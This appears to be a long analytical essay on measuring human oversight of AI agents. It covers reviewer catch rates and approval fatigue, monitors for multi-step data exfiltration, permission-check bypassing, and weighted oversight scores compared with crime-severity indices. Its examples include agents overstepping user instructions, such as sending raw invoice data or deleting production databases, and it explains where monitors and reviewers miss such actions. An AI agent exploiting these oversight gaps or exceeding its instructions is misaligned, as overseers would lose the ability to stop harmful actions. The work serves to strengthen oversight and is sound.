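The EU is replacing the law behind these rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*, legislators reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. In April 2026, the law firm expected the new regime by late 2027. The lawyers Zammit and Savona write that the agreed text keeps the authentication requirement, clarifies the low-value exemption and calls for the European Banking Authority to update the technical standards. The amounts may therefore change.

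A running total works for any harm that adds up, so a company could also limit how many customer records an agent can read between approvals.

### A harmless read and a harmless message

A running total doesn't help when the harm comes from combining different kinds of action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name, so only someone who knows where the file's contents came from can see the problem.

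Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into which file and compares each proposed action with the user's original instructions. They tested it on 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, and it detected 69 (86.2%). Without its record of earlier steps, it detected only 16 (20.0%). The 80 cases are variants of 16 scenarios, so the percentages are less certain than they look, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

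People also need to see the history. In a study with 80 volunteers, those who saw a plain approval request let through 55.0% of the harmful actions. Those who also saw the user's instructions and a full log let through 32.5%, and those whose screen connected the relevant earlier steps to the proposed action let through 24.2%. Most of the improvement came from seeing the instructions and log, and the further drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be due to chance.

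### Scoring a whole sequence

One way to include history is to keep grading each tool call separately but let its class depend on what came before, as Waghmare and Sufi's software does. Once an agent has read data in a session, any later action that could send data out moves to R4, their highest class, unless every destination is on an approved list.

Researchers tested the rule on recorded runs, some of which included attacks. They could identify the action responsible for 29 of the successful attacks. The rule would have required approval before all 29 of those actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that only distinguishes reads from writes. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have required only nine more approvals than the simpler rule. But the 11 additional actions it caught all depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. When the researchers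 treated such visits as ordinary reads, the rule caught no more of these actions than the simpler one.

Another way is to give the whole sequence a single grade, as *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* does with its top level. That study compared three model judges with a programmed reference and found that they were wrong by less than 0.4 of a level on average. However, all three graded the worst sequences, in which an agent stole data and then deleted it, two levels too low. Only two scenarios were of this kind, so the finding is tentative, but a low average error can hide large errors in the class that matters most for oversight.

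*LatentRiskBench* (2026) tested whether a model could tell if the last action broke a written policy, given the policies, the user's intent and the earlier steps. Where the answer depended on earlier steps, the model agreed with the majority of human raters with a kappa of 0.83, and it recognised 92% of the actions they considered violations. This is more encouraging, though deciding whether an action breaks a written policy is easier than deciding how serious it is.

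Either approach needs a rule for where a sequence begins and ends. If the software deletes its history at the end of each session, it won't connect a customer list the agent read on Monday with an email it sends on Tuesday. But keeping the history indefinitely means that every message will soon follow some sensitive read, and the top class will fill with routine emails. Tracking which data went into which file, as Hossain and colleagues' monitor does, avoids much of this, but it depends on complete records. When some records were missing, the monitor detected only 63.8% of the violations that depended on earlier steps.

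The grading method also changes the oversight rate. If a company grades the forty €25 payments one by one, it has no serious actions. If it grades them as a single sequence, it has one serious item, and it is unclear whether six approvals count as oversight of the whole sequence. If it keeps a running total, the six payments that take the total over the limit are serious, and a person approved all six.

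The running total is the most useful of these because it still measures each tool call separately and identifies when a person can still stop the agent. But the resulting rate of 100% makes oversight look better than it was, since €850 of the €1,000 went out without anyone's approval. The company should report that amount next to the rate.

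## Which actions should a person review, and does review catch mistakes?

A review costs somebody's time, and it pays off only if the action is wrong and the reviewer notices. A company should therefore have a person review an action when

p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, d is the reviewer's catch rate, and c is the cost of the review. The left-hand side is the average loss that one review prevents.

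| | Read a file | Delete a production database |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is wrong (p) | 1% | 1% |
| Loss if it goes ahead (L) | $1 | $500,000 |
| Catch rate (d) | 0.5 | 0.136 |
| Average loss prevented (p × L × d) | $0.005 | $680 |
| Cost of the review (c) | $1 | $1 |
| Worth reviewing? | No | Yes |

Reviewing a file read would save only a cent on average, even if the reviewer caught every mistake. The deletion is worth reviewing even though this reviewer misses about six out of seven mistakes. If the chance of a mistake (p) is 1%, a review costs $1, and the reviewer catches 13.6% of mistakes, any action that could lose more than about $735 is worth reviewing. If the catch rate drops to 5%, the threshold rises to $2,000, so a company whose reviewers miss more mistakes because they are tired should have them review fewer actions.

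A cost of $1 is about right for a careful review. In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds when reviewers saw a plain request and 38.6 seconds when they saw the user's instructions and a full log. At $100 an hour, those decisions cost $0.45 and $1.07. The rule also ignores that reviewers refuse some harmless actions. In the study, they refused 8.3% of harmless actions when they saw plain requests and 12.5% when they saw the log.

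The catch rate combines three steps that Srivastava separates in a similar formula for monitoring: detecting the failure, acting in time and containing it. A reviewer who spots a mistake before approving an action only has to refuse the request. A person watching a live log may recognise a mistake too late to stop it, as anyone watching the nine-second deletion at PocketOS probably would have.

A $1 review reduces the average loss from the deletion by $680, from $5,000 to $4,320. Under the rule, reviewing is better than doing nothing, but that doesn't make the deletion safe enough to allow. A 48-hour recovery period would probably reduce the loss far more than a review.

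### What the rule leaves out

The rule considers each review separately, although they all use the same person's attention. Suppose one more review lowers the catch rate on a later production deletion by two percentage points. Reviewing the file read then costs $1 in time and adds $100 to the expected loss from the deletion (0.01 × $500,000 × 0.02). A company can therefore make itself less safe by reviewing too many actions, even if each passes the rule on its own. It would do better to rank actions by the loss a review prevents and review them in that order until its reviewers' attention runs out.

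The rule also requires a monetary value for every loss, but money cannot compensate for a death or make a published home address private again. Srivastava refuses to convert such harms into money. For actions that risk them, the consequence class should determine whether a person must approve or whether the agent may act at all, regardless of the result of the multiplication.

An average also may not show whether a single loss could ruin an organization. A $500,000 loss that a bank could absorb might put a small software firm out of business. Srivastava therefore asks for a separate estimate of "stressed loss", the loss in a severe but plausible scenario. More monitoring can lower the average loss without lowering the stressed loss, for example if twenty agents fail at once and overwhelm the people who respond.

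### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The 0.136 in the table comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving the prompt ran nothing dangerous, and the vendor recorded each tester's choice.

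The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Claude Code's auto-mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers stopped. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
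| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* explains that the value of a second check depends on how it performs on the first check's misses, not on its overall accuracy. Adding a person after the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Each review would still be worth about $28 for the $500,000 deletion, but less than $1 for most other actions. The value for the deletion supports Anthropic's advice that people should keep reviewing high-stakes production changes themselves.

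The experiment is large enough that chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the low figure doesn't come from disagreement about borderline cases.

The study's main weakness is that the testers were not working on their own code. A developer who might lose a week of work, or have to explain an outage to a manager, has more reason to read the prompt and knows better which folders matter, so 13.6% is probably too low for people at work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and real mistakes are often harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command. The true figure for working developers could be much higher or lower, though it would have to be several times higher to match the classifier.

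The classifier's 89% also comes from easy cases. It missed most of the dangerous actions on the deliberately ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues used. Anthropic does not report what share of harmless prompts the testers refused, and a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but differences between testers could also account for some of the drop, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. People who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they could be overrepresented among those who saw the command late if its position depended on how far a tester had got. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the position.

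Anthropic also sells auto mode, which did better in the comparison, although its severity grading of real sessions favoured auto mode too. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) responded on his weblog the day after the announcement. He accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe, but pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting hostile instructions.

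Volunteers in a study by Hossain and colleagues stopped 45% of harmful actions when they saw only a plain request, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The volunteers made twelve decisions each, half of the requests were harmful, and reviewing was their only job. Anthropic's testers saw one bad prompt in a long run of good ones, which is much closer to a developer's normal work.

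### What approval rates show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Its earlier figure for permission prompts was 7%. The company suggests many users approve by reflex.

We can't tell from the 3% rejection rate whether Anthropic's users review prompts carefully unless we also know how many of the prompts deserved rejection. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is dangerous. A reviewer who caught every dangerous prompt and approved the rest would reject 0.1% of them, far fewer than the users do. A careless reviewer who rejected one prompt in thirty at random would match the users' rate but approve nearly all the dangerous prompts.

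The 39% is more encouraging because it shows that the same people don't approve everything. However, a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and users often have opinions about how to do a job. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, since the agent hasn't started yet. Someone may reject a plan because it puts a button in the wrong place, but that is weak evidence that they would notice that step nine deletes customer records.

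Approval rates also leave out the prompts that people have switched off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks. Too many prompts can therefore lead people to pay less attention to each one and to switch some of them off.

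### A model of a tired reviewer

Turan models approval fatigue with one equation. A reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before they start to tire. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20% at 65 requests, and it stays there.

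Turan applied this to the same 125 coding-agent actions that the three model personas had sorted. Turan had labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. A guard, here a set of rules and a language model, gives each action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the rest are sent to the reviewer, or "escalated" in Turan's terms, so a lower threshold escalates more actions.

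| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at that rate | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |

In this simulation, sending every action to the reviewer lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, whereas sending 64% of actions lets through about 35. This is because the reviewer is less likely to catch a dangerous action after handling more requests. If a dangerous action comes up after 60 requests, the reviewer has a 30% chance of catching it. If the guard had let 30 harmless requests run without review, the same action would come up after 30 requests, and the chance would be 90%. Past a certain point, sending fewer actions to the reviewer makes the total rise again, because the guard starts to let dangerous actions through as well.

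This shape follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires. If the reviewer never tired, escalating every action would stop every dangerous one, and a middle rate would not be best. Turan says this directly and describes the result as a reason to run a study with people, not a substitute for one.

The model also assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake at first, but Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The decline later in the session fits the model's general idea, but two data points from different groups of people aren't enough to estimate the slope of the decline or a reviewer's capacity.

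*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue and adding deliberate pauses at important points. In Turan's model, bringing in a fresh reviewer after every 25 requests would catch everything, but in Anthropic's experiment rotation could at best have kept the catch rate near 17%. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of automation erodes the skills a reviewer needs, and rest wouldn't restore those.

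### Coverage and catch rate

An approval requirement protects a company only if harmful actions reach a reviewer and the reviewer stops them:

protection = coverage × catch rate

Coverage is the share of harmful actions that somebody reviews before they take effect, and protection is the share that somebody stops. The table combines Anthropic's figures with coverage values chosen for illustration.

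| Arrangement | Coverage | Catch rate | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 100% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| A person approves every action, after 50 prompts | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| A person sees half of the harmful actions, early in a session | 50% | 17% | 8.5% |
| The classifier checks every action | 100% | 89% | 89% |

A company could truthfully report that a person approved 100% of its high-consequence actions and still stop fewer than one in seven of the harmful ones. It could also raise its oversight rate from 50% to 100% and become less safe, if the extra prompts lowered the catch rate from 17% to 5%.

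Even a class-specific oversight rate measures only coverage, not whether review catches mistakes. It also only approximates coverage of harmful actions, because it counts all the serious actions that people reviewed. If people tend to skip review on rushed evenings, when mistakes are also more common, the rate will overstate coverage of harmful actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* similarly notes that its coverage measure for automated checks "counts executed checks, not their soundness". It recommends reporting coverage by type of requirement, so that many easy checks can't hide a hard one that wasn't run.

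*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to both factors in people reviewing finished work. Each of 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. The programmers had been told that passing those checks didn't guarantee correct code.

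The researchers had usable results for 71 of these tasks. Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of them (91.5%), but found and fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71 (39%). Much of the checking, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work, could not have helped. In five cases the participant produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

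Participants didn't realize how much they were missing. In 79% of the failed tasks, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An oversight rate based on activity would have been 91.5% for these sessions, and reviewers would have reported being satisfied in a survey. Skill seemed to matter more than experience with agents, which made no measurable difference. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the defects and the six beginners fixed 16.7%, though both groups were small.

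### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Real harmful actions are too rare, and too often go unnoticed, to show how many a reviewer misses, so the alternative is to plant some. Srivastava proposes giving a company no credit for human oversight until it has tested its reviewers with planted errors at a realistic workload. The test should measure how many errors reviewers catch, how often they stop something harmless, how quickly they escalate a problem and whether they tend to defer to the machine.

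The reviewer must also be able to block or reverse the action. If they can't, Srivastava's method treats the claim of oversight as refuted, however alert they are. A team's test of its own reviewers doesn't count for high-consequence actions, so someone independent has to test them.

Showing that a reviewer rarely misses errors takes many planted errors. By the formula Srivastava uses, a reviewer must catch 29 out of 29 to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 10%, and 299 out of 299 to show that they miss fewer than 1%. If one prompt in a hundred contains a planted error, the 29-error test takes 2,900 prompts, or about 13 hours at 16 seconds each. Showing that reviewers are bad takes much less work. If they catch 14 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is almost certainly below 25%.

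Anthropic's experiment suggests a safe way to run such a test, because it changed only the text of the prompt. A company could do the same with its own developers working on their own code, which would remove the experiment's main weakness. It would have to tell them afterwards that the command was fake, so that nobody looks for damage that never happened.

A company should test reviewers at the moment of decision. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested AI models, not people, as supervisors of agents in a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or a cancellation, the supervisor could let it proceed or replace it. The test included runs that were going well, so that false alarms counted, and every interruption carried a small penalty. One of the models best at diagnosing failed runs afterwards was the worst at preventing failures live. People may differ,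 but a company shouldn't assume that someone who writes excellent incident reports will also catch mistakes in time.

Srivastava concedes that planted-error tests are expensive and that companies can game them, and nobody has yet shown that the wider method improves decisions. A company could raise its score by planting obvious errors, warning its staff or running the test when they are not busy. A published catch rate would therefore need a description of the errors and how often they appeared.

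Seeing test results may also lead people to review more carefully. Between the two halves of their study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the increase, since the study had no group without feedback, but several participants said that learning of their failures had made them check more carefully.

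### Do fewer, more serious prompts get better attention?

Much of the case for sorting actions by consequence depends on the assumption that people will read ten serious prompts more carefully than a hundred mixed ones. The assumption is reasonable and roughly matches how practitioners describe their own behaviour. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported that how closely they watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt, as well as on trust, time and tiredness. A participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study admitted to checking less because the study's tasks "felt low stakes".

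The study closest to a direct test of weighting oversight by consequence does not support the idea. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan varied how many of the actions people had to decide on.

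| Who chose the prompts | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved, when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the person decided on every action | 18 | 40.3% |
| A model, which passed on the doubtful actions | 10 | 46.1% |
| The person's own rules, set in advance | 10.9 on average | 66.8% |

The first two rows are the fairer comparison because Yan assigned people to those groups at random and both groups saw all seven unrequested actions. The group shown eight fewer harmless prompts approved slightly more of the unrequested actions, though with 34 and 44 people in the groups, the difference could easily be chance. Approval rates for the one permanent deletion, of an old work timesheet, were almost identical at 35.3% and 36.4%.

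The 66.8% is harder to interpret because those participants saw an action only if they had earlier chosen "ask" for that kind of action, and Yan recruited some of them later without random assignment. Most people chose "ask" for nearly everything and then approved the actions they were shown. Yan can't tell why, but having written the rules may have made them feel that the agent was already under control.

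Yan's study is still a weak test of the assumption. Eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes won't tire many people, so a shorter list could do little to reduce fatigue. Several of the unrequested actions were also trivial, such as buying $12 of travel insurance, and nobody stood to lose anything.

Other results suggest that the mix of prompts matters. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. If one success can make people less alert, a long run of harmless prompts may do the same, and a list with more real problems might keep them alert. But the 11 tasks came from only six people. The gap between Hossain and colleagues' volunteers and Anthropic's testers also fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence because the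 two studies differ in so many other ways.

None of these studies shows directly that people pay better attention to prompts when they are fewer and more serious. To find out, researchers could randomly assign developers to approve either every action or only the high-consequence ones, over full working days on their own projects, and plant the same dangerous commands in both groups. Until then, the safer argument for asking people about fewer actions is that it saves time. Yan's participants spent 120 seconds on ten prompts and 142 seconds on eighteen, with no clear loss of protection from seeing fewer.

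## Should consequence enter as a weight or as separate rates?

A company that has sorted its agents' actions into consequence classes can report an oversight rate for each class. It can also give every action a weight and combine them all into a single figure, the weighted oversight score:

weighted oversight score = Σ(w × o) ÷ Σw

Here w is an action's weight, o is 1 if a person oversaw the action and 0 if not, and Σ means a sum over all the actions. If every weight is 1, the score is the ordinary oversight rate. If a payment has a weight of 50 and a file read has a weight of 1, approving the payment raises the score as much as approving fifty reads.

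### Two deployments

Suppose two companies each deploy an agent, and in one month each agent takes 9,900 minor actions and 100 serious ones. In Deployment A, people oversee 80% of the minor actions and 10% of the serious ones. In Deployment B, they oversee 20% of the minor actions and 95% of the serious ones.

| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor actions overseen | 7,920 of 9,900 (80%) | 1,980 of 9,900 (20%) |
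| Serious actions overseen | 10 of 100 (10%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Average oversight rate | 79.3% | 20.75% |
| Weighted score, serious actions count 10 times | 73.6% | 26.9% |
| Weighted score, serious actions count 100 times | 44.8% | 57.7% |
| Serious actions that nobody oversaw | 90 | 5 |

With a weight of 100, A's numerator is 7,920 + 10 × 100 = 8,920, and the total weight is 9,900 + 100 × 100 = 19,900, which gives 44.8%. The two deployments tie when

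7,920 + 10w = 1,980 + 95w

so w = 5,940 ÷ 85, or about 70. Someone who thinks a serious action matters 50 times as much as a minor one should rank A first, and someone who thinks it matters 100 times as much should rank B first. Few people could defend either number against the other.

The tie at 70 depends on the share of actions that are serious, so a standards body could not look it up as a constant. If 200 of the 10,000 actions were serious and all four oversight rates stayed the same, the tie would come at about 35.

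A weighted score, like the plain average, also shifts when the mix of actions changes. If A's serious actions doubled to 200 of its 10,000, its score at a weight of 100 would fall from 44.8% to 33.0%, even though its staff were as careful as before with both kinds of action.

A company can avoid this problem by giving each class a fixed share of the score. If each class supplies half, A scores 45% and B scores 57.5%, however many actions of each kind the agents take. But somebody still has to choose the shares, and A would lead if serious actions supplied less than about 41% of the score.

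### What separate rates give up

Reporting 10% for A and 95% for B requires no weight. Readers who have these rates and the class sizes can calculate a score using any weight they choose, but they can't recover the rates from a score of 44.8%. This is a strong reason for a company to publish the rates even if it also publishes a score.

One drawback of separate rates is that they often don't produce a ranking. Suppose Deployment C has the same mix of actions, and people oversee 50% of the minor ones and 90% of the serious ones. B has the higher rate for serious actions, and C has the higher rate for minor ones. Many people would probably prefer C, which has the higher weighted score unless a serious action counts more than 594 times as much as a minor one. But the rates alone give a clear order only when one deployment does better in every class.

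The same difficulty arises with trends. If B's oversight of serious actions slipped from 95% to 93% while its oversight of minor ones doubled to 40%, the weighted score at a weight of 100 would rise from 57.7% to 66.6%. With separate rates, B's managers would have to decide for themselves whether the change was an improvement. With four classes, they would have four trends to reconcile and no single trend line to show a board that asked for one.

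The plain count of serious actions that nobody oversaw, 90 for A and 5 for B, ranks the companies without needing a weight. It is also the closest of these figures to what people worry about, because in each of those cases no person could have stopped a serious mistake. But the count grows with use. If B's agent did twenty times as much work at the same rates, 100 of its serious actions would go without oversight, more than at A. A company should therefore publish the count as a measure of exposure, along with the rate, which measures its oversight practice.

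### Where could the weights come from?

Expected monetary loss, which seems the most objective source of weights, can reduce the weighted score to the class-specific rate for serious actions while making it harder to explain. The earlier comparison put the loss from a mistaken file read at $1 and from a mistaken deletion of a production database at $500,000. If these were the weights for minor and serious actions, and mistakes were equally likely in both, A would score 10.0% and B 95.0%, the same as their rates for serious actions.

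Money weights cause a different problem when serious actions vary in size. One $500,000 deletion would count as much as 500 payments of $1,000, so the score could jump from month to month depending on who was available for a few large actions. Some harms also can't sensibly be given a dollar value.

Experts could choose the weights instead. For a system that scores the risk of financial agents, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, give each of an agent's tools a weight by severity:

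| Tool | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 |
| Reads from an outside service | 1.0 |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 |
| Makes irreversible changes, such as executing a trade | 5.0 |

An irreversible change therefore counts ten times as much as an internal read. Narayanan and Nagaraj designed these weights to rate toolsets, so they aren't to blame for the result of a different calculation. But a company that used the ten-to-one ratio in its oversight score would rank A far above B.

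Experts on crime have chosen very different ratios between serious and minor offences. *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud, 2016) reviews earlier work, including a scheme based on Pennsylvania's sentencing scores in which a murder counts 14 times as much as a minor misdemeanor. In a scale built from public ratings, the top offence counts more than 300 times as much as the bottom one. A would rank ahead of B at a ratio of 14, but behind it at a ratio of 300.

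Incident reports are a third possible source, but they cover only failures that have already happened and been reported. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared two hospital teams' predictions of errors involving two antibiotics with three years of incident reports. The teams had foreseen the kind of error in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed.

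The people who reported the incidents rated them all as causing no harm or minor harm, whereas the teams had mostly given the same failures a severity between 5 and 7 out of 10. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have imagined the worst outcome, while the reporters had seen the actual one. Both views are useful for weighting an agent's actions, but they would lead to quite different weights. A company whose agent has never deleted a database would have no incidents on which to base a weight for deletions. After one harmful deletion, it might set a very large weight based on that single case.

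### Canada's Crime Severity Index

Canada is a good test of weighting by consequence because it has published a crime statistic weighted by seriousness since 2009. The traditional crime rate counts a murder and a minor theft equally. According to Statistics Canada's *The Crime Severity Index*, thefts under $5,000 and mischief together made up about 40% of police-reported crime, so they had a large influence on whether the rate rose or fell.

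In the Crime Severity Index, an offence's weight is the share of convicted offenders who go to prison multiplied by their average sentence in days. In Moreau's *Understanding and using the police-reported Crime Severity Index*, murder has a weight of over 8,200 and property theft has a weight of 29. Statistics Canada multiplies the number of each offence by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the population. It then scales the result so that Canada's figure for 2006 equals 100.

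The index reveals changes that the crime rate misses. Between 2004 and 2006, Canada's violent crime rate fell slightly because police recorded fewer minor assaults. Over the same period, attempted murders rose by 22% and robberies by 10%, and the violent version of the index rose by 4%. An average oversight rate could miss a similar change if people approved more test runs and fewer payments.

The statisticians who built the index also considered basing weights on public opinion, financial cost or maximum penalties. *The Methodology of the Police-Reported Crime Severity Index* (Babyak, Alavi and colleagues, 2009) says they chose court sentences partly because Statistics Canada already collected them nationwide. When an offence had too few convictions, they borrowed a weight from similar offences with the same or nearest maximum penalty. Borrowed weights accounted for only about 1% of the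 index. The share would surely be much larger for agents, since most companies have no record of most of the accidents they fear.

Babyak and colleagues tested how much the choice of weights mattered by doubling those for robbery, homicide, assault and weapons offences in a simulation. The trend still depended mainly on how many crimes occurred. Rankings were less stable, since Ontario and Quebec had the lowest provincial crime rates but Prince Edward Island and New Brunswick had the lowest scores on the index. A weighted score therefore seems safer for following one place over time than for comparing places with different mixes of crime. It is probably also safer for following one agent over time than for comparing agents that take different mixes of actions.

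Sherman and colleagues object to Canada's weights because they come from the sentences judges impose. Judges consider an offender's record and circumstances as well as the harm done, but a murder harms the victim equally whether the murderer is a first offender or a serial killer. Sentences also shift with the news, which is why the University of Cambridge describes them as "shifting sands". Sherman and colleagues instead use the starting points in official sentencing guidelines, which set aside the offender's history. They argue that these weights have democratic authority because Parliament delegated the task of writing the guidelines. No such official guidelines exist for AI agents' actions, so a company would have to write its own, and it would have an interest in the result.

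North Battleford, a city of about 14,000 people in Saskatchewan, had the highest index of any sizeable Canadian municipality for a decade. Yet *It's been a long time running* (Hodgkinson, 2022) found that violent crime did not make up an unusually large share of its crime compared with other municipal police areas in the province. In an interview published by 620 CKRM, a Saskatchewan radio station, Hodgkinson said that mischief had been driving the city's score. A homicide has a weight of about 7,000 and an act of mischief about 30, but enough mischief could still make a city look like the most dangerous in the country. Deployment A's score benefits in the same way, because at a weight of 10 its minor actions still supply about 91% of the total weight.

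Small populations add to the problem, because one homicide gives North Battleford a rate of 7.14 per 100,000 people but gives Saskatoon, a much larger city nearby, a rate of 0.37. North Battleford's mayor told CTV News, in *How a Sask. city changed the way the Crime Severity Index is reported*, that the city struggled to attract doctors and teachers because people looked it up and saw it at the top of the list. After a conference with North Battleford and ten similar communities, Statistics Canada agreed in 2024 to stop ranking cities by the index and to add explanations to it. Moreau now writes that the index "is not intended to be used in isolation". The official advice took fifteen years to address how people used the number, and a published oversight score would tempt buyers and journalists to make similar league tables.

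### Multiplying ranks

Engineers have argued for longer about a score called the risk priority number. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method for anticipating faults, a team lists the ways something could go wrong. It rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect, then multiplies the three ratings. The product runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first.

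These ratings, like the consequence ratings for agents' actions, are only ranks, and multiplying them gives odd results. Shebl and colleagues give the example of two failures, both rated 8 for detection. One is rated 3 for severity and 8 for probability, the other 8 for severity and 3 for probability, and both score 192. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the score of the mild, common failure but only 24 to that of the grave, rare one. The scale also has large gaps, since only 120 of the 1,000 numbers can occur. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed" from a technical perspective.

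A company would make a similar mistake if it numbered its consequence classes from 1 to 4 and used the numbers as weights, because the ranking would depend on the numbers it chose. With minor actions at 1 and serious ones at 4, A would score 77.3% and B 22.9%. If the company had numbered the same classes 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, A would score 16.3% and B 88.2%.

The car industry has since replaced the number with a table. Teams look up each combination of ratings to get a high, medium or low priority for action, with severity counting most. VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) lists this change among the main revisions to the industry's method.

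A table is easier to defend than a product, but it doesn't guarantee that severe failures get attention. In *Application of an updated severity-based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026) had nine hospital physicists rate 63 possible errors in radiotherapy. For the main comparison, they used the highest severity and the lowest probability that any physicist gave each error. The new table selected 7 errors as high-risk. The older approach selected 30, because it took the top quarter of the risk priority numbers and added every error with a severity of at least 8.

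Fourteen of those 30 qualified only because of the added severity rule. One was planning software that fails to recalculate the radiation machine's output after someone changes the treatment. The multiplied score had ranked these fourteen too low, and the new table also left them out, presumably because the physicists considered them unlikely. Rangel and colleagues prefer the table because it produces a shorter and more stable list. For oversight, though, the crude severity rule is the one worth copying. A company can set a minimum oversight rate for its top class of actions that more oversight of other classes can't offset, and it needs to measure that class's rate separately to check whether it has met the minimum.

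### Sampling rare actions

Checking whether a person really oversaw an action may require reading the log around it. A company with millions of actions can check only a sample, and a simple random sample wastes most of the effort. Of 1,000 actions drawn at random from B's 10,000, only about ten would be serious, so each would move the estimated oversight rate for serious actions by ten percentage points.

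B would do better to check all 100 serious actions and a random 900 of the minor ones. This method, stratified sampling, takes the same amount of reading and gives the serious rate exactly. To get the overall average, B has to weight each class by its share of all actions: 1% × 95% + 99% × 20% = 20.75%. Pooling the 1,000 checked actions would give 27.5%, because serious actions make up a tenth of the sample but only a hundredth of the agent's work.

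A clean sample proves less than it seems to. Suppose a larger company checks 100 of its serious actions at random and finds that people oversaw every one. With 95% confidence, the highest share of unsupervised actions that fits this result is

1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

or about 3%. If the true share were 3%, a sample of 100 would still come back clean about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 4.8%). For a company whose agents take 50,000 serious actions a year, 3% would be 1,500 actions with no human involved. By the same formula, Srivastava calculates that it takes 2,995 clean results to show that a rate is below 0.1%.

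Very large samples solve this problem if somebody separates out the serious actions. The roughly 8,000 irreversible calls in Anthropic's sample would be enough. For a rate r estimated from n independent calls, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) ÷ n)

The margin of error is largest when r is 50%, where it is 1.1 percentage points for n = 8,000. A million calls is far more than is needed to estimate the average, whose margin would be under 0.1 points, but it is about the right size for studying something that happens in eight of every thousand calls.

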